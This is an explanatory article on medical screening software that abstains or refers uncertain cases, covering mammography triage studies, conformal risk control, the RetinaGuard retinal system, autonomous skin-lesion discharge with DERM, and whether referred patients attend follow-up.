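Poor image quality is the easiest of these problems to detect, because a program can measure sharpness, brightness and contrast before it checks for disease. To detect instability, developers often run the model many times with random parts switched off and measure how much the results differ. Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to detect, because a model may return a steady, extreme score for a kind of image that was never in its training data, and the score alone doesn't reveal the problem.

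Uncertainty about whether a person has the disease is different from uncertainty about whether to refer them. If the referral threshold is a 2% probability of disease, someone with a score of 50% clearly needs an examination, even though the score doesn't show whether they are ill. The difficult referral decisions are those with scores near 2%. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest at 50% when there are two possible outcomes, so a tool that abstained based on high entropy alone would abstain on clear referrals instead of the cases near the threshold.

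Abstaining is useful only if it can lead to a better next step, and the right step depends on why the tool abstained. If the patient blinked or the room was too bright, a nurse can take another photograph in a minute, and a referral would waste a specialist's time. If a cataract clouds every photograph, taking more won't help, and the patient needs an eye examination anyway. Another photograph won't help with an unfamiliar case either, so a person has to assess it. If the cause is a new camera, every patient's result is in doubt, and the clinic should stop using the scores until someone has recalibrated the software.

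Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026), in *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, make a similar distinction for software that assesses children's development from video, speech and eye movements. Low recording quality or high uncertainty can lead to a repeat recording instead of a referral or reassurance. If no recording is usable, the software returns "insufficient information". They warn against treating missing data as normal, so the software should not record a neutral gaze when the camera loses track of a child's eyes. They propose this design but report no trial of it.

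Patients need to hear which of these happened. A man told only that "the computer couldn't read it" may go home believing that his eyes are fine or that they can't be treated.

| Result | What the message should tell the patient |
|---|---|
| Referral | The test found a raised risk and has not established a disease. Roughly how many people in 100 with this result turn out to be ill. Which examination comes next, where and when. |
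| No referral now | The risk is low but not zero. When to have the next test, and which symptoms are a reason to see a doctor sooner. |
| Repeat the capture | The picture was not clear enough, so there is no result yet. Staff will take another one before the patient leaves. |
| Could not be assessed | There is no result, good or bad. A named person or clinic will take over, by a given date. |

When the referral threshold is low, it is important for the first message to include the patient's estimated risk. A patient just above a 2% threshold has about a 98% chance of being healthy, and a letter that leaves this out will frighten people needlessly.

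### Two thresholds in breast screening

Much of the early evidence on abstention comes from mammography. In *MAMMO*, Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2018) trained one network to classify mammograms and another to predict which of those classifications a radiologist needed to check. On data from 8,162 patients, the combination cut radiologists' readings by 42.8% and was more accurate overall than radiologists alone. But a fifth of these patients had cancer, a far higher share than in a screening population.

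The larger study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), used 1,193,197 past examinations from eight German screening sites. The software scored each examination from 0 to 1, and the researchers set two thresholds. The software classified examinations below the lower threshold as normal. It classified those above the upper threshold as suspicious, which the researchers called a "safety net". A radiologist assessed the rest. The researchers called this "decision referral", meaning that the software passed the decision on an image to a radiologist, not that it sent a woman to a clinic.

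They chose the thresholds on a separate set of examinations. In the main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had contributed nothing to its development:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
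| Software alone, classifying everything | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software with two thresholds, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software did worse than a radiologist when it had to classify every examination. When it left examinations scoring between its two thresholds to a radiologist, the combination did better than the radiologist working alone, and the software correctly classified 63.0% of examinations as normal. The strictest lower threshold reduced that share to 44.5% and, with the upper threshold unchanged, raised sensitivity to 91.0%.

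These results come from a simulation that was optimistic in places. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every classification the software made. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so a sensitivity of 100% means finding every cancer that two radiologists found between them. Cancers that both overlooked don't lower the measured sensitivity of the radiologists or the software. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

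A later version went into use at 12 German sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 women screened there in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Some of the difference in detection may come from the radiologists' choices about when to use the software, although the researchers adjusted for who read the mammograms and for the software's prediction. The MASAI trial in Sweden also reported that more cancers were detected with AI.

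The radiologists also kept reading the 56.7% of examinations that the software classified as normal. Among these 262,055 examinations they found 45 cancers.

### Putting a limit on unsafe decisions

Leibig and colleagues found thresholds that worked on one set of examinations and checked them on others. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that adds a mathematical limit on the average error. The method needs a score for how likely the software's decision is to be wrong, which is different from the risk of disease. The score does not have to be calibrated, but a poor one will leave few cases for the software to decide.

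The procedure for a screening tool goes like this:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable rate of unsafe automated decisions, say 2%.
2. Collect n cases with known correct answers that played no part in building the tool. This is the calibration set, say 1,000 cases.
3. Start with a threshold so strict that the software decides nothing, and loosen it gradually. At each step, count the cases that the software would now decide alone and get wrong.
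4. Stop at the loosest threshold that still satisfies (n × observed risk + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.
5. From then on, accept the software's decision when a case passes this threshold, and send every other case to a person.

The observed risk is the number of unsafe acceptances divided by all n cases, so n × observed risk equals the number of unsafe acceptances. With 19 unsafe acceptances, the formula gives 20/1,001, just under 2%, and with 20 it gives 21/1,001, just over 2%. The calibration set may therefore contain at most 19. With fewer than 49 calibration cases, the result would exceed 2% even with no unsafe acceptances, so the software could not decide any cases.

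The added 1 stands for the next patient. If this patient comes from the same population as the 1,000 calibration cases and all 1,001 are shuffled together, the patient is equally likely to be any one of them. Nobody yet knows whether the software will get this patient wrong, so the formula counts the patient as an error, which is the worst case. If at most 2% of the 1,001 are unsafe acceptances with that error included, the chance that the next patient is one of them is at most 2%. The argument also requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the number of unsafe acceptances.

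*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, notes that the limit is an average over the choice of calibration cases as well as over future patients. A clinic that draws an easy calibration set will get a threshold that is too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that the software missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many single divisions must have exceeded 10%. The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the software does much worse.

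The 2% limit also counts errors as a share of everyone screened, including people whose cases went to a human. If the software decides only 200 of 1,000 cases, it can get 19 of them wrong, almost 10% of its decisions, and still meet the limit. When a disease affects 1% of people, software that declares everybody healthy is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets the limit too. For a rare disease, developers therefore have to set α far below the prevalence or run the procedure only on ill people, which limits the share of ill people the software misses.

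It would be more natural to limit the error rate among the cases that the software decides. But the original proof fails for this rate, because it can fall when the threshold loosens if the software makes few errors on the newly accepted cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such error rates. The extended guarantees depend on how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set.

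None of this holds when the population or the camera changes, because the next patient is no longer interchangeable with the calibration cases. If only the mix of patients has changed, say towards older people, developers can give older people in the calibration set more weight. Reweighting doesn't work for a camera whose pictures resemble nothing in the set. In the London study's older data, the same mammography software recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one model of machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

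### RetinaGuard

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas in a system for retinal photographs. An image model decides whether an eye is normal and which of 24 diseases it shows, and the rest of the system estimates whether that decision is safe to accept. A decision is unsafe if it is wrong about whether the eye is normal or if it misses a disease that is present. An accepted decision may be that the eye is diseased, so accepting a decision does not always mean clearing the patient. RetinaGuard names diseases when it accepts a decision, so it is referral-first only in doubtful cases.

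The data came from RFMiD, a public collection of 3,200 photographs taken with three cameras and labelled by two senior experts. The researchers used 384 photographs to set the acceptance threshold and 640 for the final test. In the test set, 79% of the eyes were abnormal, far more than in any screening programme.

The system first measures nine properties of the photograph, such as sharpness and contrast, and refers the case if the picture is too unusual. A clinic would take another photograph instead, but the researchers had only stored images. The main model, RETFound, then makes its decision and repeats the calculation 20 times with random parts of the model switched off. From the spread of the results, a statistical model estimates the chance that the decision is unsafe. The system runs a second image model, the verifier, only when the result is likely enough to change the outcome to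 justify the computing time. Finally, the system compares the estimated chance with a threshold from conformal risk control.

To find out whether this machinery helps, Sulman and colleagues compared it with simpler methods that refer the same number of cases. One refers the cases where the main model's confidence is lowest, and another uses a calibrated measure of uncertainty. They ran the comparison with two versions of RETFound, one trained less effectively than the other:

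| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions among 640 | 280 | 229 |
| Caught by RetinaGuard when referring 20% of cases | 119 | 82 |
| Caught by lowest-confidence referral at 20% | 88 | 68 |
| Cases RetinaGuard accepts at α = 5% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| Cases lowest-confidence referral accepts at α = 5% | 10.3% | 33.1% |
| Cases calibrated uncertainty accepts at α = 5% | 28.0% | 38.4% |

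RetinaGuard was clearly better with the weaker version but lost most of its advantage with the stronger one. There, it still caught more errors than both simpler methods at every referral rate, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At a referral rate of 5%, it caught 26 errors, compared with 12 for lowest-confidence referral. The verifier added little because it was also wrong in 160 of the 229 unsafe cases. It was more accurate than RETFound by the researchers' main measure, so a clinic might reasonably ask why it should not use the verifier as the main model. The researchers kept RETFound because they were studying when a given model may act alone.

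The conformal limit held approximately. At α = 5%, the stronger version unsafely accepted 5.5% of all cases in the test set, and an average of 4.9% over new random splits of the data. But it accepted only 37.7% of cases, so about one in seven of its accepted decisions was unsafe. A separate procedure directly limits the unsafe share of accepted decisions, but it could guarantee only that this share was below 20%, with 90% probability.

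Sulman and colleagues then degraded the photographs artificially. Under severe blur, 72% of the main model's decisions were unsafe, yet the average estimated chance of an unsafe decision fell from 0.357 to 0.125. This is a strong argument for checking the picture separately. Without the quality check, unsafe acceptances reached 53.1% of all cases under the worst kind of damage, and with it they stayed at or below 28.0%. The worst remaining problem was severe loss of contrast, which the check only partly detected. The check worked much better with the weaker version, reducing the worst figure from 60.2% to 7.7%.

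The hardest test was ODIR-5K, a collection of photographs from a different population and other cameras. RetinaGuard referred 87.4% of them, but unsafe acceptances still made up 6.8% of all cases, above the 5% limit, so the guarantee did not hold on this dataset. The software accepted only 12.6% of cases, which means more than half of its acceptances were unsafe. Some of these may be errors in the labels, which the researchers derived from diagnostic keywords.

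The study has other limits. Its two main models differ only in how the researchers trained them, so they provide little evidence for a general rule about strong and weak models. The study also treats every missed disease as equally bad, although the threshold formula depends on how bad a miss is. Calling the verifier selectively cut computing time by about 30%, but this saved only a tenth of a second per photograph, too little for a clinic to notice.

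## What happens to people the tool does not refer, and may it clear them alone?

When a screening tool refers a healthy person, a clinician usually discovers the mistake at the confirmatory examination. An ill person whom the tool does not refer has no such examination, so clinicians discover the mistake only if symptoms appear or a later test finds the disease, and by then the person may be at another clinic. A screening service can therefore count its false alarms within weeks but may never learn how many cases it missed.

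A negative result can also effectively rule out the disease, even if the tool is described as non-diagnostic. A doctor who looks at a mole and says it is harmless has ruled out skin cancer, and for the patient, software that ends the assessment with "no referral now" has done the same.

### False reassurance and how programmes limit it

False reassurance is unjustified confidence after a negative result that was wrong or has gone out of date. Suppose a woman finds a lump four months after a clear mammogram and puts off seeing her doctor because the last result was fine. The doctor may also be slower to investigate. If the mammogram missed a cancer, screening has delayed her diagnosis, and she would have been better off without it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS, the British health service, on new treatments and technologies. In its *Safety considerations*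 for skin cancer software, NICE says that false negatives are potentially a greater concern than false positives because they can delay diagnosis and worsen the outcome.

The simplest safeguard is to schedule the next test. This works well for diseases that progress slowly, such as diabetic retinopathy, where a missed case will often still be treatable a year later. It is much less suitable for melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread in that time.

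Patients also need advice about symptoms, which they should follow even if the tool has cleared them. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes a letter advising patients whose lesion the software labels benign to keep watching it and to seek help if it changes or worries them. This advice is sensible for a mole on the arm, but it helps much less with retinal damage, which may cause no symptoms until the person is losing sight.

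In an audit, clinicians re-examine a random sample of the people the tool cleared. Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, suggest that software might clear low-risk mammograms if there were periodic audits. They also want programmes that use AI to screen low-risk women less intensively to set stopping rules in advance, in case more cancers appear between screenings.

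Small audits find few missed cases, however. In the German breast screening programme, there were 45 cancers among some 262,000 examinations that the software classified as normal. Auditing a random 1% would have meant rereading about 2,600 mammograms, with nearly a two-in-three chance of finding no cancer.

### MASAI: a radiologist reads every mammogram

Developers and health services differ widely in how much human review they give to negative results. Four arrangements cover most of the range:

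| Arrangement | Who assesses a person with a negative or low-risk result | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI breast screening trial | One radiologist, instead of two | The next routine mammogram |
| DermaSensor | The doctor using the device | The doctor keeps an eye on the spot, or refers anyway |
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Nobody | Another test at a later date |
| DERM, used without a second reader | Nobody | Discharge, with advice to watch the lesion |

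MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared AI-supported screening with the European standard, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, so at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

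The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Some of these develop after the screening, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% were already detectable on the previous mammogram. The rate is therefore an imperfect measure of missed disease, but it includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

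*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could exclude a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test.

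The 12% fall reported in headlines is uncertain, because the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers also needed some luck to exclude a 20% rise. With about 90 interval cancers in each group, they could do so only if the AI group's rate came out roughly 11% lower. If the two rates had been equal, a rise of about a third would still have been possible.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, but this difference overstates the reduction in missed cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra cancers raise the calculated sensitivity, even though some would probably have surfaced only after the two years and others might never have caused harm.

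An earlier analysis of the MASAI trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. But Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. The trial is good evidence for having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk mammograms, but it did not test letting AI clear them alone.

### DermaSensor: advice to a doctor in the room

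DermaSensor is a handheld device that doctors use on suspicious spots on the skin. It displays "investigate further" or "monitor". The doctor can also see the spot and ask about its history, and may refer the patient whichever result appears. The main study behind the device's authorization found high sensitivity and low specificity.

Suppose doctors use a device with 95% sensitivity and 25% specificity on 1,000 suspicious spots, 60 of which are cancer. It flags 57 of the cancers and 705 of the 940 harmless spots. It labels the other 238 spots "monitor", and three of them are cancer. The risk of cancer in this group is about 1.3%, compared with 6% among all 1,000 spots. This is useful, but the device cannot save much specialist time because three-quarters of the harmless spots still need a further look.

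The British company Skin Analytics reports a similar trade-off for its product DERM+. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a test on 992 images of lesions. The software identified 93.7% of the melanomas but recognized only 24.4% of the harmless lesions, about 117 of 479, as harmless. The lesions were unusually difficult, since doctors had already selected all of them for biopsy.

As with RareAlert, having a doctor involved protects the three people with a missed cancer only if the doctor still makes an independent judgement after reading "monitor". If a doctor who meant to refer a patient decides not to because of the device, the doctor's suspicion no longer protects that patient.

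### LumineticsCore: a referral or a later test

In the next arrangement, no clinician checks the result. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how it returns a result during the visit without a specialist or a remote reading service. People with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others come back for another test. Professional societies recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes.

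*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study the FDA based its authorization on. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, and a specialist reading centre graded the disease. The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in at least one eye, defined as reaching a set level on a standard severity scale or having swelling in the centre of the retina.

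The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the required 85% and 82.5%, and could assess 96.1% of participants. It missed about one in eight of the 198 participants (23.8%) who had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence, roughly 4 in 100 people with a negative result have disease the software should have flagged. Others have mild retinopathy, which it is not designed to detect, so a negative result does not mean the eyes are healthy.

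*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the tool as a way to find people who need a specialist, and says that it does not make final diagnoses. That is accurate for the people it refers. The others have only the software's result until their next test, so their safety depends heavily on that test and on their coming back for it. If the software's errors were independent from one year to the next, it would miss fewer than 2% of ill people twice in a row. The true figure could be higher because the software may overlook the same faint damage again, or lower because damage that gets worse is easier to see.

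### DERM: discharge without review

DERM, also from Skin Analytics, clears people whose doctor already suspects cancer. In England, a family doctor who is worried about a skin lesion refers the patient to an urgent pathway. At a clinic, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM labels it as benign or as one of several cancers or precancers, and picks the most serious label if more than one fits. If every lesion is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. A dermatologist looks at the rest, including lesions unsuitable for the software, such as those that are too large or covered by hair.

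HealthDay (2026) reports results from two hospital sites that used skin cancer software without human review. The report does not name the product, but it is almost certainly DERM, which its maker calls the only skin cancer software with Europe's highest class of device certification. The sites managed 8,391 patients this way, and 86% consented to an autonomous decision. The software classified 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, the sites discharged 31% and 25%.

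The researchers estimate that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments, or about 20 minutes per patient. The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, against 43% with face-to-face care. False negatives were "rare", and the researchers found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. But these are conference results, and HealthDay doesn't give the number of false negatives or the length of follow-up. La Roche-Posay, a cosmetics brand, paid for part of the study.

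An older study has more detail because dermatologists checked every discharge. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed DERM at two NHS hospitals. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed each case that the software marked for discharge and could send the patient on to the hospital's dermatologists. The hospitals changed from one version of the software to another during the study:

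| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Patients the reviewer sent on instead | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Skin cancers found among those sent on | 12 | 0 |

With version A, the reviewer stopped the software from discharging 12 people with cancer, or about 8 in every 1,000 it would have discharged. With version B, the reviewers disagreed with the software at least as often but found no cancers. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was now good enough to stop reviewing low-risk lesions.

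### The dispute over autonomous clearance

Supporters of letting the tool clear people on its own argue that the time dermatologists spend checking harmless moles makes people with unrecognized melanomas wait longer. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, only 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, and England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacancies. NHS England reports that about 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred in 2023/24 did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day target. Thomas and colleagues add that about a quarter of melanomas are found at non-urgent or follow-up appointments, for which patients wait longer.

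They also argue that dermatologists miss cancers. In one study in NICE's review, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% and dermatologists working from photographs had 97.0%. In another, DERM had 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person had 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, but neither formally tested whether the methods were equivalent.

DERM's specificity was 45% in one study and 73% in another, which weakens the argument that software is more consistent than dermatologists. That argument rests on software applying the same rule every time, while estimates of specificity for dermatologists working from photographs range from 35% to 84%.

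Having a person check the cases the software clears does find cancers it missed. NICE's external reviewers estimated that this check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of them cancer, that means about one missed cancer instead of three. The company charges £17 per check, and its own reviewers send around 40% of the cases back to the hospital, which uses up much of the time the software saved.

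Critics doubt that the published figures support removing the check. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title as the 2023 study, point out that DERM assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases. They also note that when version B arrived, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one hospital and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. New software could not change how many of the patients whom doctors referred had cancer, so a likelier explanation is that many biopsy results had not come back. If so, the zero in the table may be partly due to ending the count too soon.

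Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, answered that the missing quarter consisted of lesions outside the software's intended use or without a usable image, and that dermatologists assessed them. They also denied counting people awaiting biopsy as benign. But they conceded that missing results could bias the accuracy figures and that "further missed cases of cancer may emerge". They were reassured by the good results of the first period, when follow-up was more complete. This is doubtful reassurance, because in that period the human check led to the 12 cancers being found.

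Lay members of the NICE committee wanted a professional to look at a suspicious lesion in person, because skin cancer can kill. They also feared that people would not trust a negative result from software alone and would go back to their family doctor. If enough did so, the hospital would save time but family doctors would have more work. Clinical experts were also concerned about people who have a skin disease other than cancer. DERM recognizes only a few benign conditions, so a person with an untreated skin disease may simply move to the slower queue.

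There is the least evidence for people with black or brown skin. In the 2023 study, only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and one was an invasive cancer. NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review these patients' results for now.

The two sides also disagree about responsibility. One of the British Medical Association's principles is that the law must clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Skin Analytics argues in *BMA*, its commentary on those principles, that autonomous discharge makes liability clearer because no clinician takes part in the decision. The manufacturer of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. Such an arrangement may settle who pays compensation, but not who is supposed to notice a missed cancer when nobody is following the patient.

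NICE has moved towards the supporters' position. Its *Draft guidance* (2024) recommended more research before any NHS use. After an appeal, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect evidence, with monitoring and, where necessary, human review. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a human check and removing it once they are confident in how the system works locally. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would begin using DERM that autumn.

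The company is also extending clearance beyond the hospital. In June, Skin Analytics (2026) presented DERM Zero, which assesses lesions from an ordinary smartphone photograph, including in pharmacies. The hospital figures may not hold there, because the hospitals used specialized lenses and trained staff, and a doctor had already examined the patients.

### How many cleared people must a study follow?

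Missed cancers are rare, so a study has to be very large to detect a small increase in them. To compare two equal groups, one with human review and one without, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of missed disease with review and p₂ is the higher rate the study should be able to detect. The figure 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

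For breast screening, MASAI's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women can serve as p₁. For skin lesions, Skin Analytics says that DERM correctly rules out cancer 99.5% of the time. If this is a negative predictive value, as the wording suggests, about 5 in 1,000 discharged people have skin cancer. The table uses that as the starting rate.

| Increase to detect | Women screened, per group | Skin patients discharged, per group |
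|---|---|---|
| 10% | 937,000 | 330,000 |
| 20% | 245,000 | 86,000 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 16,000 |
| 100% | 13,000 | 4,700 |

In the conference study, between about 2,100 and 2,600 people were discharged without review, if its percentages refer to all 8,391 patients. Even with a comparison group of the same size and complete follow-up, the study would have been too small to detect a doubling reliably.

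For mammograms, an increase in interval cancers that is large enough to matter may still be too small for any trial to detect. If the German programme had cleared every examination that the software marked normal, it would have missed the 45 cancers that radiologists found in them, or about 0.1 per 1,000 women screened. That would raise the Swedish rate of interval cancers by 5% to 6%, and a trial would need about three million women in each group to detect the difference. Having radiologists keep reading the negatives for a few years and counting the cancers they find is far more practical, although the count would leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss.

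Follow-up has to last long enough for a missed cancer to become apparent. In mammography that means until the next screening, about two years in MASAI. The 2023 skin study counted a cancer as missed by the service if the patient came back with it within six months. That seems short, because some skin cancers grow slowly and people put off returning. One or two years would be a more sensible minimum. Checking discharged patients against the national cancer registry would also help, since they may go to a different hospital.

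Skin Analytics expects the rollout in South East England to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each freed appointment means one discharged patient, the region will need more than three years to discharge 86,000 people, and another year or two to follow up the last of them. It could then detect a 20% increase in missed cancers around 2031, provided there is a comparison group of the same size. Pooling data from other regions would bring the date forward. NICE's three-year period for collecting evidence ends in 2028.

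## Does a referral lead to an examination and treatment?

When a tool flags someone who is ill, it has done nothing for their health until a clinician examines them. A programme's yield therefore depends on referral completion, the share of referred people who attend the confirmatory examination, as much as on the accuracy of the software:

Share of ill people diagnosed = tool's sensitivity × referral completion × confirmatory test's sensitivity

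If the tool detects 90% of ill people, 60% of those referred attend the follow-up examination, and the confirmatory test detects 90% of the ill people who attend, only about 49 of every 100 ill people screened receive a diagnosis (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.486). The tool misses 10, another 36 are referred but don't attend, and the test misses about 5 of the 54 who do.

Improving the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would take a lot of work and would raise the number of diagnoses from 49 to 53. Raising attendance from 60% to 66% would have the same effect. The formula is accurate only if ill people attend as often as the healthy people the tool flags by mistake. That may be roughly true of diabetic retinopathy, which often causes no symptoms early on, but it is less likely for a disease that makes people feel unwell.

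### Who attends after a retinal screening

Most of the evidence on attendance comes from eye screening in people with diabetes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 Americans aged 8 to 21 to two groups. In the AI group, LumineticsCore checked photographs of the eyes during a diabetes appointment, and patients heard the result immediately. In the control group, staff explained why eye examinations matter and referred everyone to an eye care provider.

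Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the control group. The 100% completion rate is less impressive than it seems, because the photographs counted as the examination and staff took them before the patients left.

Referral completion was lower. The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the 22% is a share of the whole group, most of whom probably had healthy eyes and none of whom had a worrying result. The number of patients who saw an eye care provider was similar, at 16 flagged patients and 18 control patients.

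The software seems mainly to have changed which patients saw an eye care provider. A retina specialist reviewed the photographs, and the resulting estimates of sensitivity (100%) and specificity (78.9%) imply that about ten of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. None of the 18 control patients who saw a provider had it. If the control group also included about ten people with the disease, as expected after random assignment, none of them saw a provider. With numbers this small, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

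An earlier randomised trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, comes closer to isolating one cause of attendance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a review of six studies. The software had already flagged all 275 participants. Of these, 136 learned their result on the spot from a colour-coded report. The other 139 heard by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

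The table shows all six studies in the review:

| Study | What the comparison group received | Attended with AI | Attended without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (ACCESS) | A referral for everyone, with education | 64% | 22% |
| US, adults in primary care | A referral for everyone | 55% | 19% |
| US, adults, past records | Remote grading by people | 36% | 12% |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | Grading by people, with a later result | 52% | 40% |
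| China | Grading by people | 78% | 58% |
| Thailand | Grading by nurses | 89% | 71% or 77% |

Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group and describe the smaller difference as not statistically significant. Pooling the six studies, they estimate that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), or about 24 more attendances for every 100 people referred. They rate the evidence as low certainty, partly because the studies varied widely. For example, one allowed two weeks for the visit and others allowed up to a year.

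The two largest gains come from the studies that referred everyone in the comparison group, which means they compare people who have just heard that something looks wrong with people who have heard that they are due a check-up. A similar gain is possible without AI. *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral* (Joseph, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of 801 patients in India that compared referral based on retinal photographs with referral of everybody. A larger share of the photographed group attended the hospital, and a larger share had confirmed retinopathy. Much of the benefit in the American studies may therefore come from giving people a personal result, whether a person or AI reads the photograph.

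People who receive a personal result do not always go for an examination. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in Punjab, in northern India, that screened 390 people aged 60 and over. The participants received a report from the software, which advised 159 of them to visit the district hospital. A month later, 23 of those 159 (14.5%) had gone. At that rate, and with the same 90% sensitivities as before, a programme would diagnose only 12 of every 100 ill people.

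The screening took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had reason to avoid hospitals, so attendance would probably be higher now. In interviews, patients and health workers also cited poor knowledge of the disease, difficult journeys, lack of money and reluctance to seek care. Chauhan and colleagues found no significant differences in age, income or education between those who went and those who didn't, but only 23 people went, so the study could have detected only large differences.

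Low attendance is also a problem outside eye care. *Are digital and AI screening tools ready for adoption?* (Marso, 2025) summarises American research in which few people saw a specialist after a digital test suggested hearing loss.

### What the Johns Hopkins figures mean

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports on a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. In the study, 64.9% of African American patients received a referral for an eye examination with the AI tool, compared with 44.4% without it.

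These figures can't be referral rates, because the study left out patients who weren't referred. The researchers identified 3,745 adults with diabetes who had come to the hospital's eye institute for an evaluation. Primary care providers had referred 3,352 of them, and the AI screening had referred the other 393.

The percentages are almost certainly the share of each group that was African American, or about 255 of the 393 people in the AI group and 1,488 of the 3,352 in the other. This is an inference from how the researchers chose their patients, but the other figures in the announcement support it. The figures for Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, are 0.8% and 0.6%. If these were referral rates, hardly any Medicaid patients would have been referred by either route. The figures for high blood pressure, 89.6% and 82.6%, are plausible as the share of older adults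 with diabetes who have it.

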